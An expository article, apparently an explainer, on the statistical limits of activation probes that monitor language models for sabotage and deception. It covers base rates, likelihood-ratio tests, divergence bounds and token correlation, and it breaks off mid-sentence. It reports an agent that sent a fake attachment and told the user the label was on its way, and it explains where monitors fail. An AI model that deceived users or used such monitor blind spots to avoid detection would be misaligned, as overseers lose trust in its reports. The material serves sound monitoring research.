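# Information-theoretic limits on detecting misbehaviour from model activations

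## What a monitor reads and why false alarms must be rare

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token it reads or writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation monitor is a program that reads these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look like those of a misbehaving model, for instance one that is sabotaging a task or lying about its work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the aim is to catch such behaviour in time for an automatic safeguard or a human reviewer to step in, and that researchers have a poor understanding of the limits of many monitoring techniques. Some of those limits come from how people build monitors. Others apply to any monitor, because when data from two sources overlap,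 there is a statistical limit on how reliably anyone can tell the sources apart.

### From activation to alarm

The simplest way to get a verdict out of activations is a linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the version that served as a baseline when Google DeepMind built misuse monitors for its Gemini models. Take one layer near the middle of the network. Write x_j for the activation at token j, a list of d numbers, and w for a list of d weights. Multiply each number by its weight, add up the products, and average the result over the n tokens of the text:

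score = (1/n) · Σ_j (w · x_j)

Developers train the weights on labelled texts, using an optimiser to adjust w until scores are high on the harmful texts and low on the rest. They then choose a threshold, τ, and the system raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the sum works the same way with two. If the weights were (2, −1), a token with activation (3, 1) would score 5 and a token with activation (0, 1) would score −1. A text made of these two tokens would score their average, 2, which would raise an alarm at a threshold of 1.5 but not at 2.5.

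A short harmful passage in a long document barely moves the average. Kramár and colleagues addressed this with probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens, but that isn't always the better choice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining tokens on conversations where an AI's answer could do serious damage. The probes that weighed every token did best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context.

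Some probes are small neural networks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses one with about 350,000 parameters, which carries information forward from earlier tokens and gives a new score at each token. In one harmful request from the paper, the score climbs from near zero over 19 tokens, and the alarm goes off at the first token whose score is above the threshold. Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost, since they reuse numbers that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read everything could double the bill. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output speed with 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor for the probe.

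A probe yields only a score, while a monitor combines that score with a threshold and a rule for raising an alarm. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that good scores do not guarantee good alarms. One reason is that error rates depend on the alarm unit, which is what a single alarm counts against, such as a token, a response or a whole task. A monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of an agent's task, so the error rate per step does not determine the error rate per task. If each step carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor would wrongly flag nearly one in ten harmless 100-step tasks.

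### Two error rates and one curve

The benign distribution, P0, describes the activations that occur when the model behaves well, and the misbehaviour distribution, P1, describes those that occur when it misbehaves. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases from P0 that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases from P1 that do. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never increases one, so setting it involves a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

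Suppose a probe gives twelve responses scores from 1 to 7. The six benign responses score 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and the six misbehaving ones score 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. These numbers are from a toy data set in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018).

| Alarm if the score is above | Benign responses flagged | Misbehaving responses flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
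| 5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 17% | 67% |
| 3 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 83% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. Here the misbehaving response scores higher in the equivalent of 28 of the 36 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1.

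Researchers often quote AUROC, which summarises performance over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe for false claims by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 19% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns.

The ROC curve also doesn't show how common misbehaviour is. Each rate is a share within its own class, so adding a million more benign cases of the same kind would leave the curve unchanged, even though the person answering the alarms would have more false ones to check.

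### The arithmetic of rare events

That person wants to know how likely it is, given an alarm, that the model really misbehaved. This is the monitor's precision, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are misbehaviour. Bayes' theorem gives

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

As an illustration, a service that handles 10 million cases a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is misbehaviour, would see 100 misbehaving cases and 9,999,900 benign ones each day. An FPR of 1% would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day against at most 100 true ones, so even if the monitor caught every misbehaving case, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be correct. With a TPR of 0.8, the daily figures are as follows.

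| FPR | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 80 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.0008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 80 | 89% |

For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the FPR must therefore be about 0.000008, or eight false alarms per million benign cases. Improving the TPR helps little. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 20 true alarms a day, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% removes 90,000 false ones.

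The argument is an old one in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. With perfect detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be true. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be, and Axelsson thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. No experiments had tested how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. On that evidence, requiring only half of alarms to be true is a lenient standard. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea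 of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

Test sets hide the problem because researchers include many examples of what they want to detect. McKenzie and colleagues used test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes, and their best probe caught 43% of these at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, nearly 98 in 100 alarms on a balanced set are true. If the target occurred only once in 100,000 cases, about 4 in 10,000 alarms would be true.

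How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks a user, false alarms soon make the service unusable, as Alfano and colleagues stress, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe could not do that job alone. They think it is more promising as a first filter, where an alarm only sends the conversation to a check that uses more compute, and there they would tolerate an FPR of 20% or more. Kramár and colleagues built such a system, in which a language model judges only the cases where the probe is uncertain, fewer than one in ten. A filter can tolerate more false alarms, but the system as a whole still has the same problem, because a later check must find the real cases among everything the probe passes on, and it never sees any of the 100 that the probe misses.

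### Requests, acts and intentions

So far, "misbehaviour" has meant whatever the monitor is looking for. The choice of target matters because it determines which cases are labelled as misbehaviour and so belong to P1, and a result about one target may not hold for another.

A person or a second model can label a harmful request from the user's text, given a written policy. Kramár and colleagues tried to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, which was hard because legitimate security work produces very similar prompts. A model may refuse a harmful request, so Alfano and colleagues label the request and the model's conduct separately. They use a language model to split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to answer a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When the language model is unsure of an answer, it can continue with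 both possible answers, and the chunk gets a label only if all the resulting paths lead to the same verdict.

For a harmful act, the evidence is a record of what the model did. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents run errands in simulated email and shopping apps. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it created a text file with the same name, sent that, and told the user that the printable label was on its way. A judge model compares such reports with the log and marks the misleading ones. It assesses only the report, and Zhang and colleagues expressly exclude the agent's intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use a similar method to label sabotage. They give an agent a hidden side task, have a judge model find the first step that advances it, and label that step and every later one as positive.

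An intention to deceive is much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, so applying the label means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret agent after a security breach, assures the US president that all is well. Its answer includes stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, which makes it look more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. In another case, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was so hard to talk out of this that they think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

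One way to avoid this problem is to target knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this and accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: something earlier in the conversation that plainly establishes the fact, the model's answer to the same question without the pressure to lie, or knowledge of what its training must have taught it. Smith and colleagues had already judged this approach useful but incomplete, since it is still unclear whether a model playing a part is stating a falsehood. They also considered taking labels from the model's written reasoning. That works when the model writes out its plan, but any deception it leaves unwritten is labelled benign.

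Labelling errors also limit how low an FPR anyone can measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their data set of 163,016 transcripts are wrong, which is a low error rate by most standards. But if 0.74% of the "benign" cases in a test set were actually misbehaviour, a flawless monitor would appear to have an FPR of 0.74%, more than 900 times the rate that the illustrative service needs.

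### Where errors come from

Even with perfect labels, a monitor can go wrong for four reasons. First, P0 and P1 may overlap, meaning that some activations occur both when the model behaves and when it misbehaves. No detector that reads those activations can then avoid every error. Second, the probe may be too simple. For example, a weighted sum can miss a pattern that a richer detector would find in the same activations. Third, the developers may have too little data and so end up with poor weights or a badly placed threshold. Fourth, the traffic may differ from the data they used to build the monitor. Kramár and colleagues encountered this kind of distribution shift when probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

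## The best possible test on a single activation

To isolate the effect of overlap between P0 and P1, suppose the other three sources of error are absent: the developers know both distributions exactly, they can use any alarm rule they can write down, and the traffic is what they expected. The monitor receives a single activation and either raises an alarm or doesn't. For a given FPR, how high can its TPR be?

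### Ranking activations by likelihood ratio

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson answered this in 1933. Write p0(x) and p1(x) for the probability densities that P0 and P1 give to an activation x. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p1(x) / p0(x)

and it measures how many times more probable the activation is under misbehaviour than under good behaviour. The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns the rule that raises an alarm whenever L(x) exceeds a threshold γ. No other rule with the same FPR, or a lower one, has a higher TPR.

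Flagging a group of activations raises the FPR by the probability that P0 gives to the group, and raises the true positive rate by the probability that P1 gives to it. The likelihood ratio is therefore the gain in true positive rate per unit of FPR. For a given limit on the FPR, the best test flags the activations with the highest ratio first and works down until it reaches the limit. If it reaches the limit partway through a group with equal ratios, it flags a random share of that group.

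The proof takes a few lines, and *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) sets it out in much this way. Let A* be the set of activations that the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and let A be the set that some rival rule flags at no greater FPR. Activations in both sets contribute equally to both rules. Those only in A* have p1 greater than γ·p0, and those only in A have p1 no greater than γ·p0. Adding up over the two leftover regions gives

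P1(A*) − P1(A) ≥ γ · (P0(A*) − P0(A)) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the first rule's TPR minus the rival's.

Lowering γ from infinity to zero traces out a ROC curve, and no other rule can reach a point above it. The curve's slope at each point equals γ, because the next activations to be flagged are those with ratio γ. The curve therefore flattens as γ falls, which makes it concave. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) points out that an inferior score's curve may not be concave. If part of a probe's measured curve isn't concave, and this isn't just noise, it is a sign that a better rule exists for the same data.

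TPR/FPR equals the likelihood ratio of the flagged activations, averaged over benign traffic. In the illustrative service, where one case in 100,000 is misbehaving, half of the alarms are true only if this average is about 100,000. The overlap between benign and misbehaving activations therefore allows a useful detector only if some activations are about 100,000 times as likely under misbehaviour as under benign traffic, and if these make up a decent share of misbehaving cases.

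Nobody can write down p0 and p1 for the activations of a real language model, but developers can still use the likelihood ratio indirectly. One way is to train a probe to estimate the probability of misbehaviour given an activation. That probability always rises with L(x), whatever the base rate, so a perfect estimate would rank activations in the best possible order. Another way is to reduce the data to something simple enough to model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) did this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for a different problem, detecting whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They could not compute the likelihood ratio over whole trained models, so they replaced each model with one number, its loss on the example (a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer). They trained other models with and without the example, fitted a Gaussian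 to each set of losses, and used the ratio of the two densities. At low FPRs, this caught ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks did.

### Two bell curves

A case with an exact answer shows how the lemma plays out. Let P0 and P1 be Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and let their centres lie d standard deviations apart. If x is the distance from the benign centre, in standard deviations, then

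L(x) = exp(d·x − d²/2)

This rises steadily with x, so the best rule is to raise an alarm when x is large enough. The same holds for activations with thousands of numbers, provided both distributions are Gaussian with the same variances and correlations. The log ratio is then a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, so a linear probe with the right weights is the best possible test, and x is its score on a standard scale. If the variances or correlations differ between the two distributions, the log ratio also contains squares and products of the numbers, which a linear probe cannot compute.

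Write Φ for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a given value, and z for the value that a benign activation exceeds with probability FPR. Then

TPR = Φ(d − z) and AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

When d = 3.29, the AUROC is 0.99, which is on the border between "very strong" and "nearly perfect" in the labels Gneiting and Vogel propose for AUROC values.

| FPR | Alarm when x exceeds | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Best possible TPR |
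|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 116 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 919 | 0.33 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 5,540 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 4.75 | 27,600 | 0.07 |

Suppose this detector ran in the illustrative service, which has 100 misbehaving cases among 10 million a day, and got one activation per case. At an FPR of eight in a million, it would catch about 15 of the 100 and raise 80 false alarms. For half its alarms to be true, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the FPR was about 0.6 in a million, and the detector would then catch around 6. This is already the best test that the two distributions permit, so more training data or a better probe would not help. Doing better requires different data, such as further activations from the same case.

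### Three ceilings

The Gaussian formulas are exact, but real activations needn't be Gaussian. Other limits hold for any pair of distributions and depend only on some measure of how far apart they are. These limits exist because an alarm rule reduces an activation to a yes or a no, and throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, turn this into a formula for a whole family of distance measures. Take a convex function f, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence D_f(P1||P0) is the average of f(L(x)) over benign activations. Among the flagged ones, L averages TPR/FPR, and among the rest it averages (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). The average of a convex function is never smaller than the function of the average, so

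FPR · f(TPR/FPR) + (1 − FPR) · f((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)) ≤ D_f(P1||P0)

Each choice of f gives a different ceiling on TPR.

**Total variation.** With f(t) = |t − 1|/2, the divergence is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that P0 and P1 give to any one event. The inequality becomes

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

A monitor raising an alarm is itself an event, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most the TV. In the Gaussian example, the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is x lying beyond the midpoint between the two centres. This happens for 95% of misbehaving activations and 5% of benign ones, so the TV is 0.90. At an FPR of 5%, the ceiling on the TPR is therefore 95%, and a monitor that raises an alarm whenever x is beyond the midpoint reaches it.

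The ceiling that TV puts on the TPR is nearly worthless at low FPRs, because it never drops below the TV. At an FPR of one in a million it is still 0.90, while the best possible TPR is 0.07. On the ROC plot, the ceiling is a straight line of slope 1 that touches the curve at an FPR of 5%. Below that FPR, the curve falls steeply away from the line, and its slope reaches 27,600 at an FPR of one in a million. TV alone cannot give a lower ceiling, because some pairs of distributions reach it. For example, if 90% of misbehaving activations never occur in a well-behaved model and the other 10% look exactly like benign ones, the TV is again 0.90, but a monitor could catch 90% of misbehaviour with no false alarms.

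**KL divergence.** With f(t) = t·ln t, the divergence is KL(P1||P0), which is the average of the log likelihood ratio over misbehaving activations. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The ceiling is now the largest TPR that satisfies

TPR · ln(TPR/FPR) + (1 − TPR) · ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)) ≤ KL(P1||P0)

For the two Gaussians, KL is d²/2, or 5.41 nats. There is no neat solution for TPR, but Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, list a simpler and slightly weaker version:

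TPR ≤ (KL(P1||P0) + ln 2) / ln(1/FPR)

At an FPR of one in a million, this is 6.10/13.8, or 0.44, which agrees with the full formula to two decimal places. Unlike the TV ceiling, this one keeps falling as the FPR shrinks, though slowly.

The order of P1 and P0 matters. KL(P0||P1) averages over benign activations, and the rare ones that look like misbehaviour hardly affect that average. In the Gaussian example both divergences happen to be 5.41 nats, but KL(P0||P1) only caps the detection rate at 0.996 when the false-positive rate is one in a million. Pinsker's inequality, a popular shortcut, is no more useful here. It bounds TV by the square root of KL/2, which is 1.64, and TV can never exceed 1.

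**The hockey-stick divergence.** The remaining choice is f(t) = max(t − γ, 0), whose graph is flat up to γ and then rises. *E_γ-Resolvability* (2015) traces the name "hockey-stick" to financial engineering. For γ of at least 1, the resulting divergence E_γ is the largest value of P1(A) − γ·P0(A) over all sets A of activations, and the same definition serves for smaller γ. Any monitor's alarm set is one such A, so

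TPR ≤ γ · FPR + E_γ

γ sets the weight on false alarms. At γ = 1, hits and false alarms count equally and E_γ is the total variation distance. At larger values, a set of activations adds to E_γ only if it is more than γ times as likely under misbehaviour as under normal behaviour.

In the Gaussian example, at an FPR of one in a million, γ = 1 gives a ceiling of 0.90, γ = 100 gives 0.48 and γ = 1,000 gives 0.24. At γ = 27,600 the ceiling is 0.07, which is the true value. For larger γ the ceiling rises, and at γ = 1,000,000 it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

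The ceiling at γ = 27,600 matches the best possible test because 27,600 is the likelihood ratio at that test's threshold. For each γ, the ceiling is a straight line with slope γ on the ROC plot. It touches the best possible curve at the point achieved by the likelihood-ratio rule with threshold γ, and never passes below the curve. A concave curve is determined by its tangent lines, so the lowest ceiling at each FPR gives the curve. Mullhaupt and Peng prove this, and it follows that two pairs of distributions with the same E_γ at every γ are equally hard to tell apart at every FPR.

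It also explains why KL falls between the other two. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) shows that KL is a weighted integral of hockey-stick divergences over all γ ≥ 1, taken in both directions. KL therefore reflects the steep part of the curve near zero FPR, but combines it with the rest of the curve.

| FPR | Best possible TPR, d = 3.29 | TV ceiling | KL ceiling | Lowest hockey-stick ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
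| 1% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.001% | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001% | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

At 1% the KL ceiling is looser than the TV one and excludes nothing. Neither is better everywhere.

### What a useful monitor would need

The KL inequality also works backwards. Suppose an operator wants to catch 90% of misbehaviour at an FPR of one in a million. Putting those two numbers into the left-hand side gives

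0.9 · ln(900,000) + 0.1 · ln(0.1) ≈ 12.1 nats

The last denominator, 1 − FPR, is close enough to 1 to ignore. No detector can meet the target if KL(P1||P0) is below this minimum. The Gaussian pair with AUROC 0.99 has a divergence less than half the minimum. Each further tenfold cut in the FPR raises the minimum by about 2.1 nats.

This minimum is attainable, but only when every flagged activation has the same likelihood ratio, 900,000, and all other activations also share a single ratio. Two Gaussians need a much larger KL, 18.2 nats, to reach the same target. This corresponds to a separation of d = 6.03 and an AUROC of 0.99999. The log likelihood ratio of a misbehaving activation then has a mean of 18.2 and a standard deviation of 6.03. The mean has to be this high for 90% of misbehaving activations to clear the threshold of about 10.5.

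A KL of at least 12.1 nats is necessary for good detection but doesn't guarantee it. If 1% of misbehaving activations never occurred in a well-behaved model and the other 99% looked benign, KL would be infinite, but the best monitor would still catch only about 1% at a tiny FPR. Even a trivial difference can make KL infinite. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, compare software systems that serve the same language model. They note that KL diverges if one system samples each token from the 20 most likely candidates and the other from the 30 most likely. They recommend TV because it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes sense for checking whether two systems produce nearly the same text. TV is the wrong measure for rare alarms, because an error of 0.01 in estimating it is 10,000 times the FPR in question.

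Mullhaupt and Peng suggest that estimating these divergences could reveal the best possible performance before anyone trains a classifier. This is harder at low FPRs, because the relevant E_γ depends on activations that a well-behaved model produces perhaps once in a million cases. A probe's scores cannot establish the best possible performance either. Turning an activation into a score discards information, so the distributions of scores are at most as far apart as those of the activations. A bad ROC curve therefore shows that the probe is bad at this task, but not whether the activations contain enough information to do better.

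### Why AUROC does not fix performance at low FPR

The best possible test on the Gaussian pair lost most of its detections as the FPR fell from 1% to one in a million. The best possible tests on two other pairs with exactly the same AUROC give quite different results. In the "hidden" pair, all misbehaving activations fall in a region that also contains 2% of benign ones, and the two kinds are indistinguishable within that region. In the "split" pair, 98% of misbehaving activations never occur in a well-behaved model, and the other 2% are indistinguishable from benign ones.

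| Pair of distributions, all with AUROC 0.99 | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Gaussian, d = 3.29 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Split | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The hidden and split pairs also have the same TV, 0.98. At an FPR of one in a million, a monitor can catch 98% of misbehaviour in the split pair but only 0.005% in the hidden pair, where the likelihood ratio never exceeds 50 and so the TPR can't be more than 50 times the FPR. The hidden pair is the worst case at any FPR up to 1%, because a best possible test has a concave ROC curve, and no concave curve with an area of 0.99 can fall below the hidden pair's in that range.

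A real probe has no such guarantee, because its score may not rank activations by likelihood ratio. Gneiting and Vogel show that any curve that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) without going down is the ROC curve of some score. One such curve has an area of 0.99 under it, even though its true positive rate stays at zero until the FPR reaches 1% and then jumps to 1.

A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still detect nothing at any false positive rate (FPR) below 1%. Suppose every misbehaving case scores 2, 99% of benign cases score 1, and the remaining 1% of benign cases have scores spread evenly between 3 and 4. A random misbehaving case outscores a random benign one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold with an FPR below 1% must be above 3, so the monitor misses every misbehaving case.

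All the errors in this example come from the ranking. No benign case scores exactly 2, so a rule that flagged only scores of 2 would make no errors. The example is artificial, but the same problem could easily arise in practice, because a small group of harmless cases, such as fiction about deception or legitimate security work, might score higher on a probe than real misbehaviour does.

Less contrived scores can fail almost as badly. For Gaussian scores with an AUROC of 0.99, Gneiting and Vogel's formula implies that a simple threshold with an FPR of one in a million catches 59% of misbehaviour if misbehaving scores are twice as spread out as benign ones, but only 0.0008% if benign scores are twice as spread out. In the second case, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 182, so even the best test on these scores would catch less than 0.02%.

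Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack on the privacy of training data can beat chance overall but fail at low false positive rates (FPRs). A standard attack predicts that an example was in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. They tested it on an image classifier, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 others, and it was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, its true positive rate was 0%. The attack beat chance overall only because images with very high loss were reliably not in the training set. A different attack with an overall accuracy of only 53.5% did better at low FPRs.

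### Publishing the relevant part of the curve

Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to report TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and to plot the full ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. On a linear axis, FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width, while FPRs above 50%, which no operator would accept, take up half. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.0001% to 0.001% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

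Researchers in that field took up the advice. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes TPR at low FPR as the primary measure in recent work. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it together with the area under the low-FPR part of the curve, and keeps the full AUROC only for comparison with older papers. Work on activation probes has begun to do the same. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) plots TPR at an FPR of 1% alongside AUROC and notes that this TPR can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes uses.

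One low-FPR figure is a big improvement on AUROC, but it doesn't determine the rest of the curve either. The probe of Zhang and colleagues caught 19% of deceptive runs at an FPR of 1% and 57% at 2%. Its AUROC was 0.979, and two Gaussians of equal spread with that AUROC would give a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%, nearly four times what the probe achieved. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn and detections per run.

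## What is gained by watching many tokens and episodes

In the Gaussian example, the best test on a single activation had an AUROC of 0.99 but caught only 7% of misbehaviour at an FPR of one in a million. A language model computes new activations at every token, and an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each observation contains a little evidence, a monitor can combine it. How much this helps depends on whether the observations provide separate evidence and whether the misbehaviour lasts long enough to affect more than one of them.

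### Stein's lemma and Chernoff's exponent

In the most favourable case, a monitor receives n independent activations, either all from P0 or all from P1. Independent probabilities multiply, so the log-likelihood ratio of the whole record is the sum of the n separate log-likelihood ratios. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule raises an alarm when this sum exceeds a threshold t.

Records with a sum of at least t are each at least e^t times as probable under P1 as under P0. Their total probability under P1 can't exceed 1, so under P0 it can't exceed e^(−t). Under misbehaviour the sum grows by KL(P1||P0) per observation on average, and after many observations it is usually close to n·KL(P1||P0). The operator can therefore put t slightly below that value and still catch a fixed share of misbehaviour, such as 90%. The FPR is then roughly

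FPR ≈ exp(−n · KL(P1||P0))

This is Stein's lemma, and no test has a better error exponent. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) states it for independent observations from a single distribution, with a finite KL divergence. The exponent is the same whether the operator wants to catch 50% of misbehaviour or 99%. According to *Finite-Length Bounds on Hypothesis Testing Subject to Vanishing Type I Error Restrictions* (2021), the exponent stays the same even if the miss rate falls to zero as n grows, provided the miss rate falls more slowly than exponentially.

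Suppose each observation separates two Gaussians by d = 1, which gives a KL of 0.5 nats and an AUROC of 0.76. At an FPR of one in a million, a detector using a single observation would catch fewer than one misbehaving case in 10,000. Stein's lemma gives an estimate of 13.8/0.5, or about 28 observations, to catch 90% at that FPR. The exact number is 37, because the target needs a separation of 6.03 standard deviations and the sum of n observations provides √n. The square of 6.03 is a little over 36.

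The estimate of 28 is too low because it ignores how much the sum varies between misbehaving records. With 28 observations, the sum averages 14 under misbehaviour with a standard deviation of 5.3, so a test with the required FPR would catch only 70% of misbehaving records. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, give a correction that grows with √n. They use 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 25% of the time to show how inaccurate Stein's estimate can be without it. If a test can miss the 60% coin at most 1.6% of the time, its lowest possible false-alarm rate is about 1 in 1,000, whereas Stein's estimate is 1 in a million.

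An operator might want misses to become as rare as false alarms, perhaps because a single miss could be a disaster. If both errors must shrink exponentially at the same rate, the best rate is Chernoff's exponent,

C = max over s between 0 and 1 of −ln ∫ p1(x)^s · p0(x)^(1−s) dx

and both errors fall roughly as exp(−n·C). For two Gaussians of equal spread C is d²/8, a quarter of the KL. With d = 1, getting both errors down to one in a million takes 111 observations by this estimate and 91 exactly. Chernoff's result makes the same assumptions as Stein's: independent observations, known distributions, and a record that is either good or bad throughout.

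### Stopping when there is enough evidence

A monitor doesn't need a fixed number of observations. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up log likelihood ratios until the sum reaches an upper limit, where the monitor raises an alarm, or a lower limit, where it clears the model. For the target of 90% detection at one false alarm in a million, the upper limit is ln(0.9/0.000001), or 13.7, and the lower limit is ln(0.1), or −2.3.

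The average sum at stopping equals the average number of observations times the average log ratio of one observation. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this identity to plan tests of AI agents, and it also gives the average length of the test here. Under misbehaviour, the sum stops near 13.7 nine times in ten and near −2.3 otherwise, for an average of 12.1 nats. At 0.5 nats per observation, the test takes about 24 observations on average, compared with 37 for the fixed-length test. A single activation needed the same minimum of 12.1 nats to meet this target.

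Wald showed that no test with the same error rates has a shorter average length than his sequential test. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies this result to deciding when a group of language models has debated for long enough. In its simulations, the sequential rule needed 2.38 rounds on average, about 24% fewer than a fixed-length test.

In the Gaussian example, a well-behaved model reaches the lower limit after only about five observations, and Wald's test then clears it. The test doesn't describe monitoring well at this point, because clearing a model after five tokens is safe only if a model that starts a task well also finishes it well, and an agent can behave for an hour before it does anything wrong.

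### Neighbouring tokens repeat one another

The 37 observations have to be independent, but activations at nearby tokens are correlated because a language model computes each activation partly from earlier tokens, and the topic and style of a text change slowly. A probe that scores one token unusually high by chance is likely to score the next one high too.

Suppose the correlation between scores is 0.9 for neighbouring tokens and shrinks by the same factor with each further token. The variance of an average over many tokens is then (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be if the scores were independent. It therefore takes about 19 tokens to match one independent observation, and about 700 to match the 37. Combining the scores differently would help very little, because even the best possible test on such data needs nearly 700 tokens.

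This level of correlation is realistic. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, trained a small neural network to score each token of a text for hallucination, meaning content that the source material does not support. The network used statistics of the text and the model's token probabilities rather than activations. On faithful text, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and about 22 tokens gave as much information as one independent observation.

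Correlation matters less for detecting an abrupt change. If the score normally drifts slowly, a sudden jump is easy to see by comparison with the previous token's score. In the example with correlation 0.9, the first token after a jump of one standard deviation provides 2.6 nats instead of 0.5, though each later token adds very little.

Correlation that never fades is far worse. It arises if each benign conversation has its own offset, perhaps because of its subject, which raises or lowers every score in it. Averaging removes the noise of individual tokens but leaves the offset. If the offset accounts for 5% of the variance of a benign score, then with d = 1 the separation can never exceed 1/√0.05, or 4.5 standard deviations. At an FPR of one in a million, no detector that uses only these scores could catch more than 39% of misbehaviour, however long the conversation. If the offset accounts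 for half of the variance, the limit is 0.04%. To exceed this limit, a developer would need information that reveals the offset, such as earlier scores from the same conversation when the model was known to be behaving.

### More checks mean more false alarms

Many monitors don't add up evidence at all, and flag a task if any one step scores above a threshold. False alarms then compound, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. With n independent chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p, a benign task has an FPR of

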